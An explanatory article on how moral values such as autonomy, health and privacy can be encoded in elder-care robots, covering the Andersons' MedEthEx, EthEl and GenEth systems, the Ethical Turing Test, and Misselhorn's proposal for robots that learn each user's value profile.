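# Encoding moral values in care robots through scenarios of conflict

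## Why care robots face conflicts between values

A care robot is a machine that helps look after people who are ill, disabled or old. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) applies the term to anything from a surgical robot or a hospital delivery cart to a device that reminds patients to take their medication. In elder care, the care recipient usually lives at home or in a care home, and the carers are relatives, friends or paid staff. Some of the robot's tasks force a choice between things that matter to the care recipient.

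A woman in her eighties, for example, lives alone with a mobile robot. She sat down in her armchair after lunch and has not moved for three hours. She may be asleep or listening to the radio, or she may have had a stroke. The robot has four options.

| Action | What it serves | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Her rest, her privacy, her freedom to sit for as long as she likes | Her health, if she is ill and needs help quickly |
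| Speak to her | Her safety, at a small cost | Her rest, and her dignity if the question comes every afternoon |
| Approach and look | Her safety, since a close camera view gives better evidence than silence | Her privacy, and her sense that the home is hers |
| Call her daughter | Her safety, and the daughter's peace of mind | Her autonomy and privacy, if she did not want the daughter to know |

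The conflict arises partly because the robot is uncertain about her condition. If its sensors could establish that she was asleep, waiting would be right, and if they could establish a stroke, hardly anyone would object to the call. But the robot can get better evidence only by monitoring her more closely or more often, which reduces her privacy. Some of the conflict would remain even with perfect information. She might have fallen but be fully conscious, and not want her daughter to know because she fears a move to a care home.

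Existing products settle the matter with a fixed time limit. Hyodol, a South Korean companion doll for older people, notifies a control centre when it has detected no movement for 24 hours, according to Aju Daily (2023). In a district of the Chinese city of Hefei, door sensors in the homes of more than 600 older people alert a community worker after 24 hours without door activity. According to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), these and other devices such as smoke detectors produce around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every seven weeks. The choice of 24 hours is a judgement about values, because it spares most people a needless call but can leave someone who falls on Monday morning on the floor until Tuesday.

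### Values, scenarios and operationalisation

A moral value is something a person considers morally important in care, such as autonomy, health, privacy, safety or dignity. A value conflict is a situation in which every available action serves one value but undermines another. In the 2018 conference paper *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues define a moral dilemma almost the same way, as a situation where every possible action violates at least one value.

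A scenario is a short description of a concrete care situation with a fixed set of actions to choose from, such as the armchair case or the patient who refuses medicine. Most people could say whether the robot should call the daughter, even though few could say how much they value privacy in general. With enough such answers, a researcher can try to build a value profile, a model of which values a person holds and how that person ranks or weighs them. However, the fixed set of actions may create a conflict that another action would avoid. For example, a scenario that offers only "wait" and "call the daughter" leaves out softly asking a question, which might have removed the conflict.

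Before a robot can act on a value, someone must operationalise it, which means restating it so that the machine can detect when it is at stake and respond. "Autonomy" is too abstract to program directly. In a reminder task, respecting autonomy might mean falling silent after the second "no". In the armchair case it might mean keeping away for as long as the woman has said she wants to be left alone, and in the kitchen it might mean fetching the cake that her doctor advised against. A definition must also specify which decisions within a task belong to the person. As Dignum and colleagues point out, a customer should be free to decide whether to order a pizza but not how much to pay for it. Every definition fails in some cases. For example, a robot that treats autonomy as obedience to the last spoken instruction will obey a "go away" from someone with concussion.

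Dignum and colleagues propose to make these steps visible in a tree. At the top are the values, below them the social norms that express each value, and below those the goals that the robot can pursue. Anyone who later questions the robot's behaviour can trace a goal back to the value it came from. Their example is Robin, an imaginary robot that supports an older man, Abe, whose son Bob is the main caregiver. Robin can follow any of three orderings:

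- "Friendly": freedom of choice, then health, then security.
- "Healthy": health, then security, then freedom of choice.
- "Servant", which follows the caretaker's wishes: security, then health, then freedom of choice.

The ordering of values matters only when they conflict, for instance when Abe wants a pizza and his diet plan forbids it. The "healthy" Robin still turns on the television when Abe asks, since that request creates no conflict. Dignum and colleagues present Robin only as an extremely simplified illustration.

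In the armchair case, the "friendly" robot leaves the woman alone and the "healthy" robot checks on her, but neither ordering of values specifies when to check. If health always comes before freedom, the slightest chance of a stroke outranks any amount of disturbance, so the robot should check on her every few minutes. To set a sensible waiting time, the designer needs weights that state how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

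### Principles, learning, or both

A top-down approach to setting the ordering or the weights gives the robot principles in advance, such as "do no harm" or "bring about the best overall outcome", and the software derives the right action from them. This is useful in care because a family or an inspector can read the principles, and an engineer can check that the robot's behaviour follows from them. But the principles are hard to apply to particular cases. An action's consequences continue indefinitely, so a rule about outcomes gives the software no natural point at which to stop calculating. Programmers also can't list every relevant fact beforehand, because almost any fact may turn out to matter. Perhaps the woman slept badly last night, or perhaps today is the anniversary of her husband's death and she wants to sit quietly.

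A bottom-up approach has the machine learn from cases instead. It can pick up distinctions that nobody thought to write down, which suits care because so much depends on the particular person. But it is hard to tell when such a system has learned enough, to predict what it will do in a new situation, or to reconstruct afterwards why it acted as it did. Mistakes made while learning do no harm in a board game, but a care robot's mistakes can hurt a frail person, which is a good reason to keep purely bottom-up systems in the laboratory.

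In hybrid approaches, designers fix the list of values and the machine learns their weights. This suits a robot in one person's home rather well. Its choices mostly affect that person, so her own weighting can govern them, whereas a self-driving car needs rules that everyone on the road can accept. But the robot can't learn to weigh a value that the designers left off the list, such as dignity. The weights it learns also reflect what people chose, which may not be what is right. For example, a woman who has come to believe that she deserves little care may teach her robot never to call anyone. Dignum and colleagues make a similar point about participatory design, the practice of involving those affected in design decisions. It tends to produce results that people accept, without ensuring that those results are morally acceptable.

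### Designing for care values

All three approaches concern the robot's decision software. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for computer systems, starts earlier, when designers are still deciding what the robot is for. It assumes that using a technology promotes some values and demotes others. The method combines conceptual work on which values are at stake, empirical work with the people affected, and technical work on the features that help or hurt those values.

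The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted this method to care robots because its standard list of values did not come from care. She replaced that list with values from the political theorist Joan Tronto. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* describes how Tronto divides care into four stages, each with a guiding value: caring about someone (attentiveness), caring for them (responsibility), giving care (competence) and receiving it (responsiveness, which van Wynsberghe calls reciprocity). A designer using care-centred value sensitive design examines the context, the care practice, the actors, the type of robot, and how the care values appear in what people do. When a nurse bathes a patient, for example, a curtain drawn round the bed provides privacy.

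*Understanding the complexity of care in context*, a set of lecture slides by Van Wynsberghe, compares ways of lifting a patient in a nursing home. A nurse who operates a mechanical lift by remote control watches the remote and has no physical contact with the patient. RI-MAN, an autonomous lifting robot, would take over the whole task. The patient would then learn to trust the machine, and might be slower to trust the nurse later, when the nurse needs honest answers about symptoms. HAL is an exoskeleton that bears part of the load while a human carer does the lifting, so the carer and patient keep their attention on each other and stay in physical contact. Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL for hospitals and nursing homes but leaves room for RI-MAN in the home. This is ethical analysis rather than a trial with patients, but it shows how much the way a task is done matters. In the armchair case,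 the framework would direct a designer to consider the private home, the practice of keeping an eye on someone, and the daughter as one of the actors. It gives no procedure for choosing between attentiveness, which favours approaching the woman, and her privacy, which favours staying away.

Designers have also made little use of the method. In 2024, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* described it as widely acclaimed but reported no known empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in the Delft University of Technology thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, then tried it in a robotics company, developing navigation software for Tiago, a mobile robot meant to carry goods along the corridors of care institutions. Early interviews led Landuyt to conclude that engineers have the will to act ethically but lack practical tools for turning care values into engineering requirements.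 Landuyt had started from the common suspicion that they lack the motivation.

Some values are easy to convert into numbers. Safety, for example, can become a minimum clearance of half a metre. Dignity and attentiveness have no such computable definition, and interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the same care values differently. Landuyt also found that the method's six steps omit the coding and simulation that come between describing the robot and analysing the care practice with the robot in it. The defaults of the engineering tools then determine the robot's behaviour at that stage. For example, navigation software that minimises travel time will prioritise speed over approachability unless somebody changes what it minimises.

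As a remedy, Landuyt proposed a "prospective value hierarchy", a design aid that translates care values into technical constraints. The thesis links responsiveness, for instance, to the smoothness of the robot's path. When 20 care recipients, caregivers and managers compared the resulting behaviours, they judged identical movements differently in different care settings, which is evidence against using one set of numbers for every setting. A study of one company and one corridor robot cannot establish how engineers work in general, and Tiago never had to decide whether to call anyone. The diagnosis still applies to the armchair case. A robot can easily count minutes without movement but has no comparable measure of how it feels to be watched, so engineers are likely to build the count into the software sooner.

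### Care robots in use in 2026

Most machines in elder care leave few such decisions to their own software. The most common kind in homes is a small companion that stays where its owner puts it. The maker of one such doll, Hyodol, says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The doll talks using fixed scripts and ChatGPT, and reminds its owner about meals and medication. Users consent in advance to share certain recordings, such as those about sleep, mood and pain, with welfare workers. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) describes an eight-month deployment in which a more advanced language model took over the conversation, while people still checked a web-based system for signs of inactivity.

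Evidence on what the dolls achieve is limited. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 users, 93% of whom lived alone. After about six months, the number at high risk of depression had fallen from 92 to 51. The study had no control group, and the participants were also receiving home care services, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the doll. ElliQ, a tabletop companion sold in the United States, has a similar role. Fortune (2026) reports that users can ask it to forget details about them, which gives them some control over their privacy after they have shared those details.

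Mobile robots are rarer and cost more. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Stretch 4 in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia. A university laboratory runs the robot, which has wheels and a gripper and sells for nearly $30,000. It follows a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall, with reminders for meals, medicine and exercise. It prompts Marquis to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. O'Brien reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and could injure a frail person by falling. Humanoids do appear in institutions, and in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) watched one lead residents of a Shenzhen nursing home through tai chi.

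People have settled the main value questions for the dolls and the Stretch robot beforehand, in a consent form, an alarm threshold or a protocol on the wall. The Stretch robot asks Marquis whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no. Skipping one exercise session does little harm, but if he refuses a heart tablet, someone must already have decided what the robot does next.

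## A medication robot guided by ethicists' judgements

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked since the mid-2000s on what a machine should do when a patient refuses medicine. They ask ethicists for the right answer in particular cases, and software derives a general rule from the answers. Their first such system, MedEthEx, advises health workers. They also used its rule in EthEl, which reminds older people to take their medication, and in a small humanoid robot called Nao. Their later system, GenEth, derives rules for any type of dilemma through a dialogue with an ethicist. With Vincent Berenz, a research engineer at the Max Planck Institute, they then built a "value-driven" eldercare robot that chooses among several tasks. All of these systems are prototypes.

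In the original dilemma, a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Accepting respects the patient's autonomy, but the refusal may rest on a rumour or on depression, and the patient may come to harm without the treatment. A reminder robot faces a similar choice between accepting the refusal, reminding the patient again later, and notifying someone such as a nurse.

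### Duties that can override one another

The Andersons began with a simpler program called Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). It follows the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham in adding up pleasure and displeasure. The user estimates how pleasant each action would be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a second reminder will very likely annoy a patient a little (−1 × 0.8) and has a small chance of doing her a lot of good (2 × 0.2). The total is −0.4, so if saying nothing scores zero, Jeremy would recommend not reminding her again.

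The Andersons moved on from this kind of arithmetic because it can justify killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When these conflict, Ross leaves the answer to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever they already wanted to do, and a machine has no intuition to rely on. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons call this the "decision principle problem" and say it is a major reason the team's ethicist took up machine ethics. For a solution, they drew on John Rawls, who proposed generalising from judgements about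 particular cases, testing the result on further cases and revising it until principle and judgement agree.

For medicine they used a shorter list of duties from bioethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice and respect for autonomy. The dilemma about refused treatment involves all of them except justice. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and its likely consequences, no outside pressure such as a lack of money forces the decision, and the decision does not result from pain, medication or irrational fear.

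### Four cases out of eighteen

MedEthEx represents each action as a tuple, an ordered list with one number for each duty. The scores for harm and benefit run from −2 to +2. An action that will probably prevent severe harm scores +2 on harm, and one that will probably allow severe but preventable harm scores −2. Autonomy has only three scores, because nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient. Trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

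The program learned from four cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept, since so little is at stake.
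- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The worker should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a very large growth from his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor believes that depression explains the refusal. The worker should try again.

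Each tuple in the table lists the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The program calculates the last column by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
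| Surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The learning technique, inductive logic programming, produces rules in logical form. The program searches for a rule that is true of all four differences and false of the same four with the actions swapped. It starts from a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until no wrong answer satisfies the rule. If a stricter rule would exclude a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

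Under the resulting rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The rule fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

The dilemma allows 18 case profiles, made up of three levels of possible harm, three levels of possible benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The rule that the program derived from 4 profiles gave the right answer for the other 14. That sounds like a lot of learning from very little, but the 18 profiles fall into a simple pattern:

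- In nine, the refusal is fully autonomous, and the answer is always to accept.
- In six, it is not fully autonomous and harm is possible, so the worker should try again.
- In one, there is no harm but a large benefit to lose, and the worker should again try.
- In two, a small benefit or nothing at all is at stake, so the worker should accept.

Each training case comes from a different group, so the program was trained on one example of every kind of answer it would need. It would have learned nothing about when to press a patient from four fully autonomous refusals.

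To find the right answers, the Andersons drew on a discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the judgement of their own team's ethicist. They did not poll ethicists, but they write that their ethicist's views reflect a general consensus.

The rule they obtained consists of thresholds and has no weights. Anderson and colleagues argue that simple weights can't express how the duties relate, and two of the training cases show the difficulty. In the chemotherapy case, two degrees of harm and two of benefit must outweigh two degrees of autonomy, so the weights for harm and benefit must add up to more than the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, four degrees of harm and four of benefit must count for less than three degrees of autonomy, so the same two weights must add up to less than three quarters of the weight for autonomy. No set of positive weights satisfies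 both conditions.

However, this depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers. So the cases rule out weights on the original scale, where a believer's considered refusal of medicine scores only one point more than a refusal based on a rumour, but not on every scale.

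### From advice to reminders

Anderson's *MedEthEx* describes the adviser as a first step towards machines that can deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way. A health worker answers questions about the case, the program turns the answers into scores, and the worker is free to ignore the recommendation. EthEl, the eldercare system presented in Anderson and Anderson's *ETHEL* (2008), acts on its own conclusion. Instead of trying again, it notifies an overseer, usually a doctor or nurse.

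The main addition is that scores change over time. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain how the Nao prototype calculated them. For each medication, an overseer entered when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also entered the greatest expected benefit and the number of hours before the patient would lose it. The software used these entries to calculate how fast the scores should change after a missed dose. The robot acted once the scores crossed a threshold in its rule, which could happen within hours of a missed heart tablet but might never happen after a missed vitamin pill.

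EthEl's timing improves on a fixed limit such as the Hyodol doll's 24 hours. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, makes a similar comparison with devices that always call the physician after three refusals, and so call too often about trivial drugs and perhaps too late about important ones. But EthEl's timing depends on the accuracy of the doctor's estimates, which someone has to enter for every drug.

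Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, illustrate the idea with a hypothetical story about EthEl in an assisted living facility. On its rounds, the robot reminds a resident to take a medication meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. EthEl accepts, because respecting his autonomy outweighs the small benefit of the drug. By the second reminder, his doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without it. He ignores the robot. EthEl explains the problem to him, and when he still doesn't agree, it goes to find a nurse.

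### A dialogue that produces a rule

MedEthEx had its duties and scales from the start. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds them up as an ethicist enters cases. For each case, the ethicist describes two possible actions, names and scores the morally relevant features of each, and says which action is better. GenEth then infers duties from these judgements. For instance, if harm is absent from the better action, it infers a duty to minimise harm.

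The dialogue advances when an ethicist's judgements contradict each other. Suppose an ethicist says that a robot should notify a nurse about one refused tablet but not about another, and the two cases have identical scores. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to explain how the cases differ, not just say that they feel different. One case may involve something the other lacks, so a duty has to be added, or one drug may matter much more than the other, so the scale has to be widened. Having to explain contradictions is probably the most useful part of the method, since it makes people spell out distinctions they might otherwise leave vague.

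For medication reminders, an ethicist working with GenEth arrived at scales of −1 to +1 for minimising harm, −2 to +2 for maximising benefit and −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. Anderson and Anderson published the resulting principle. Writing Δ for the score of notifying minus the score of not notifying, the robot should notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
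- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

A positive Δharm means that notifying does better at preventing harm.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug and will come to some harm without it. Notifying the overseer prevents harm but goes against the patient's wishes, so it scores 1 for harm and −1 for autonomy. Not notifying scores −1 for harm and 1 for autonomy. The differences are 1 − (−1) = 2 for harm and −1 − 1 = −2 for autonomy. The harm condition requires a difference of at least 1, and meeting it is enough on its own for the robot to notify the overseer.

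Suppose instead that the drug would only make the patient somewhat more comfortable. Missing it causes no harm, so Δharm is 0. Notifying scores +1 on benefit and not notifying scores −1, so Δbenefit is 2. Δautonomy is still −2. The harm condition requires at least 1 and the benefit condition at least 3, so both fail. The combined condition also fails, because it requires Δautonomy to be at least −1. Swapping the two actions changes the differences to 0, −2 and 2, which meet the combined condition. The principle therefore ranks not notifying above notifying, and the robot does not notify.

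If the doctor had entered a large benefit, the scores would have been +2 and −2, a difference of 4, and the robot would have called the nurse. The patient's refusal counts the same each time. In practice, the robot notifies someone whenever any harm or a large benefit is at stake, and otherwise leaves the patient alone.

In MedEthEx, the man who refused an antibiotic on religious grounds got to make the final decision, even though he would probably die, because his refusal was fully autonomous. The reminder robot has no separate score for such a refusal, since its scale for autonomy stops at +1. His case would have a harm difference of 2, so the robot would notify the nurse. This may be defensible, because a robot is poorly placed to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the nurse can still accept it. But the man would have to defend his decision to another person, perhaps every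 day.

### The value-driven robot

The Andersons first put an ethical principle into a physical robot, Nao, in 2010. Nao is about 58 centimetres tall and can walk, recognise faces, grasp objects and hold simple conversations. According to Misselhorn, these abilities let it visit patients, bring them their medication and notify a doctor or nurse. The Andersons believe Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

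The later version covers more of the robot's day. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe it running in simulation and on a real robot. The robot has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind the patient about medication, engage the patient, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or seek a task.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses among its possible actions. The software first reduces everything it senses to ten yes-or-no facts, including whether the battery is low, whether a reminder is due, whether the patient has refused medication and whether the patient has ignored a warning. A decision tree then uses those facts to score each action on seven duties. The project's ethicist supplied the examples used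 to train the tree. Finally, the robot uses the principle to compare actions in pairs, ranks them with a sorting routine and carries out the top one.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give one filled-in matrix in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*. The scores fit a moment when a dose is due and the patient has not yet refused anything.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
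|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. The columns for charging, reminding and seeking a task each add up to −1, so the principle has to break the tie. Compared with charging, reminding is two degrees better at honouring commitments and two degrees worse at staying ready. Compared with seeking a task, it is two degrees better at honouring commitments and two degrees worse at doing good. Ranking reminding first means that a promised reminder matters more than a fuller battery or the chance of being useful elsewhere, which seems sensible when the battery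 is not low.

Sorting works only if the comparisons are consistent. Anderson and Anderson describe the ordering as transitive, meaning that if reminding ranks above charging and charging ranks above engaging, then reminding ranks above engaging. The form of the rule does not guarantee transitivity. Under the published medication principle, an action that is one degree better than another on harm and three degrees worse on benefit would rank both above and below it. This can't happen in the simple choice about a refused drug, because notifying helps with both harm and benefit. With six actions and seven duties, the ethicist's cases have many more combinations to cover.

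This robot could also respond to the woman who has sat in her armchair for three hours. It engages a patient who has been immobile for a set period, warns her if she does not respond, and notifies an overseer if the warning has no effect. The warning is a good addition because it gives her a chance to object before the robot tells anyone else. But "persistent immobility" is one of the ten yes-or-no facts, so someone still has to choose how long the robot waits before the principle is applied.

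The Andersons favor explicit principles mainly because a robot can then explain an action by citing the clause that decided the case and the earlier cases behind that clause. Liao and colleagues report that the existing version of the value-driven robot could not explain its actions, because much of what it relied on was implicit, including how it turned perceptions into scores. They propose a formal system of arguments and counterarguments to supply the explanation. A daughter who wants to know why the robot called her would need to know how it scored the situation as well as which principle it applied, since she might accept that preventing harm comes before autonomy but dispute that her mother was at risk.

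### The Ethical Turing Test

To check the principles from GenEth, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Their Ethical Turing Test gives the same dilemmas to the system and to ethicists, and the system passes if enough of its answers match theirs. Other researchers had earlier proposed comparing machines' behaviour with that of ordinary people. The Andersons prefer ethicists as the standard because people often behave badly.

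Anderson and Anderson used 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and the rest were new to it. Five ethicists answered them, including the one who had worked on the project.

| Ethicist | Answers matching the system (of 28) | Share |
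|---|---|---|
| Project's own ethicist | 28 | 100% |
| Two of the others, each | 25 | 89% |
| A further ethicist | 24 | 86% |
| The ethicist who disagreed most | 21 | 75% |

Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists agreed with the system in 17 dilemmas, and a majority did in the other 11. The project's ethicist had supplied the judgements behind the principles, so the other four are a better test of the system. Of their 112 answers, 95 (85%) matched.

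This is not a success rate for a care robot. Only about 11 of the 28 questions were new to the system, and they were spread over four areas. No older people took part. The questions also described the situations in words, so the test did not examine whether a robot could recognise a serious refusal. Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might remove misunderstandings, but it could also raise agreement by telling the ethicists which features to consider.

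The most contested question was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again, which is the original MedEthEx dilemma. The Andersons reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they point to the clearer agreement on medication reminders. But a reminder robot faces the same dilemma as soon as a patient genuinely refuses the medication.

### Whether ethicists should decide

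The Andersons accept that ethicists disagree about many things, but they think people overlook how often ethicists agree because hard cases get so much attention. They also argue that people will agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. In those cases, GenEth can at least show what the ethicists disagree about, such as which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much each should count.

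Restricting the principle to settled cases is a sensible safeguard for many uses of robots, but it is harder to apply to a robot that is already in someone's home. If the principle does not cover refused medicine, the robot's default setting will determine whether it calls the nurse, and either choice affects the patient.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have the authority to settle such questions for others. Misselhorn argues that it is unclear whether one expert is enough and what sets an ethical expert apart from anyone else. The argument draws on Rawls, who held that reasonable people disagree about moral questions because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and different life experiences lead people to weigh the same considerations differently. Rawls did not conclude that these questions have no right answers. Misselhorn concludes that people have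 a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right has special weight in care, where the decision mostly affects the person receiving it. On this view, it would be paternalistic for experts alone to decide which features of that person's situation matter.

The MedEthEx rule partly addresses Misselhorn's objection. The experts behind it agreed that a patient's fully autonomous refusal must be accepted, which leaves the decision with the patient. The objection applies more strongly to the reminder robot, whose scale no longer registers that kind of refusal.

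Misselhorn also finds the list of values too short. Harm, benefit and autonomy do not distinguish physical health from psychological wellbeing, and they leave no obvious place for dignity, self-esteem, social contact, enjoyment or privacy. It is also unclear whether these can be quantified and weighed against each other. The Andersons can reply that GenEth adds duties whenever a case requires them, and the value-driven robot has seven. But two of those, honouring commitments and staying ready, mainly concern the robot's ability to do its job, and the seven do not include privacy or dignity. To add privacy, an ethicist would have to enter a case in which it determined the right action, and someone would have to find a way for the robot to detect when privacy was at stake.

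The rule takes no account of who the patient is, and this objection seems the hardest to answer within the Andersons' method. A doctor can enter different figures for different drugs, but nobody enters how much each patient minds being reported. One woman may be glad that the robot tells the nurse about every missed tablet, while her neighbour may feel humiliated by it. If they miss the same drug, with the same expected harm and benefit, the robot will treat them identically.

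In 2020, the Andersons and Liao published work with Edmond Awad on combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy. Misselhorn describes this as an attempt to give crowd-sourced opinion some weight, but objects that the patient would then face the majority's view as well as the experts'. Public opinion could still help to choose a default or show where ethicists disagree with most other people. Misselhorn would have the robot learn from its user instead, because public opinion can't establish what the woman in the armchair wants.

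## A robot that learns its user's own values

Misselhorn's alternative to expert judgement is a robot that describes situations from daily care to its owner, offers several things it could do in each, and builds a value profile from her choices. It then uses the profile to decide how long to leave her alone in her armchair, or what to tell her clinic. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn 2019) lays out the steps for building such a robot. A 2020 article covers the methodological foundations, and the 2024 article on machine ethics in care discusses whether the robot would make its owner more autonomous. The design is still only a proposal.

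### From interviews to a value profile

Researchers first use interviews and focus groups to find out which values matter to older people who need care. Misselhorn wants to ask them directly because priorities change over a lifetime, and someone of forty can't easily predict what will matter at eighty-five. This approach follows experimental philosophy, in which researchers survey ordinary people instead of assuming what they would say. Ethicists join the discussions but do not decide the outcome.

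Next, researchers write scenarios in which these values conflict, and programmers translate the scenarios into software. Misselhorn says least about the programming. The robot has to recognise when a value is at stake in situations the scenarios don't cover. For example, it would have to work out whether asking "Are you all right?" through a bathroom door is a worse intrusion than asking it across the living room. Neither article offers a method for this, which is probably the hardest part of the project.

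During a training phase, the user chooses among the options in a series of scenarios, most simply by answering questions on a screen. From her choices, the software infers which values she holds and how she ranks them. Misselhorn suggests that software might eventually interpret her emotional reactions to the scenarios too. That seems less promising, since a frown at the words "the robot calls the clinic" might mean that she disapproves or just that she is afraid of falling ill.

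Training the robot could take a while. *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies*, by Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues, describes interviews with ten people with dementia, ten relatives and ten health professionals. The interviews produced 44 values, which the researchers grouped into 18. Comparing each pair of these 18 once would take 153 scenarios. Misselhorn calls the procedure somewhat cumbersome even with "several" scenarios.

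The robot keeps learning while in use. The user can tell it that a decision was wrong, and it adjusts her profile. She can also override it at any time. The robot checks that it is working properly, reports the results regularly, and switches itself off if it finds a serious safety problem. But a frail person who relies on it to notice a fall would then be unmonitored. Someone would have to be told about the shutdown, and she would have to agree in advance who that should be.

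### Two scenarios from daily care

Misselhorn gives two model conflicts. The first is between autonomy and health: the care recipient has not moved for a while, and the robot must choose how often and how obtrusively to intervene. The second is between privacy and health: the robot could constantly monitor her medical condition and report it to a hospital or care facility. Misselhorn does not list the answer options, so the two users below and their choices are fictional.

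Ruth once lay on her kitchen floor all night after a small stroke. When training her robot, she wants it to speak to her after an hour without movement and agrees to send her readings to the clinic. Karl dozes beside the radio most afternoons and still resents the ambulance crew that his old alarm button brought to the door. He tells his robot to wait and wants his readings to stay in the house.

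| Situation | Ruth's robot | Karl's robot |
|---|---|---|
| One hour without movement | Speaks to her, and comes over if she does not answer | Waits |
| Three hours without movement | Has called her daughter, unless Ruth answered | Speaks to him once, and comes over if he does not answer |
| High blood pressure for a week | Sends the readings to the clinic | Tells Karl, who decides whether to ring the clinic |
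| Forty minutes in the bathroom (new to the robot) | Asks through the door whether she is all right | Waits longer before asking |

Misselhorn predicts this kind of difference, with the robot intervening less obtrusively for someone who ranks autonomy high and worries little about health than for someone with the opposite profile. Producing the times in the table requires weights for the values as well as a ranking.

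Ruth and Karl could have set the first three rows themselves on a settings screen. The profile becomes useful in the bathroom case, which nobody asked them about, but it may also be wrong there. Karl might hate being disturbed in his armchair and still want the robot to check on him in a room with a slippery floor.

The two conflicts can also affect each other. Misselhorn notes that people who care a lot about privacy might decide to keep the robot off the internet. If the robot needs the internet to call for help, Karl's decision about his data also determines whether it can do so when he collapses, and he may not realise this.

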